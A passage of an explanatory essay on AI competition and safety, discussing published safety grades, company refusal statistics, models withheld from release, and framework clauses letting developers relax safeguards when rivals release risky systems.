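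A patient sponsor might prefer the slow route, which is certain to work in this example. A sponsor that feared discovery within a few years would gamble, because the slow route would produce nothing by then. Inspectors who look only for large data centres would also have the most trouble finding a project that needed few computers.

### Safety work under competition

Whether laggards cut safety work is a separate question, and published safety grades offer only rough evidence. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, graded eight companies in its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including xAI and Meta, a D or lower.

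These grades are only weak evidence that laggards neglect safety. xAI was second in the Arena ranking three months later, so a low grade did not always go with a low position. The grades also depend partly on what companies publish about their policies. Differences between companies' leaders and cultures could explain the grades just as well as the pressure of being behind.

The behaviour of a finished model is also a poor guide to whether its developer used an untested training method, because conventional and untested methods can both produce well-behaved or badly behaved models.

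SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7 is its strongest model yet at refusing dangerous requests and has an entirely new set of safeguards. On the company's own test of risky cybersecurity requests, 3.3% of those with both harmful and legitimate uses got through. Even if independent tests confirmed this, we wouldn't know whether the company had cut other safety work to catch up.

Competition doesn't always stop companies from being cautious. The leading AI companies held back some models as too sensitive for the public, according to Axios, even though they were in a close race. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models tied at 53 points in the version of the Artificial Analysis index before October's.

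Holding back a model is only a partial sacrifice, however, because the company can still use it internally and rivals cannot study it. A company further behind or short of money might also find it harder to wait, so we can't infer from the leaders' restraint that a laggard would do the same.

Some developers have also reserved the right to relax their safeguards in response to rivals. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since revised, contained a similar provision. Anthropic reasoned that relaxing its safeguards would add little risk if a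 rival had already created the same danger.

That reasoning resembles Polborn's model, in which only the least restricted technology determines the probability of catastrophe. The reasoning is weaker if danger also depends on how capable a system is or how many people use it. Suppose a laggard releases a moderately dangerous model with poor safeguards, and the leader responds by loosening the safeguards on a stronger and more popular one. The leader's system is then more dangerous, even though the laggard hasn't caught up.
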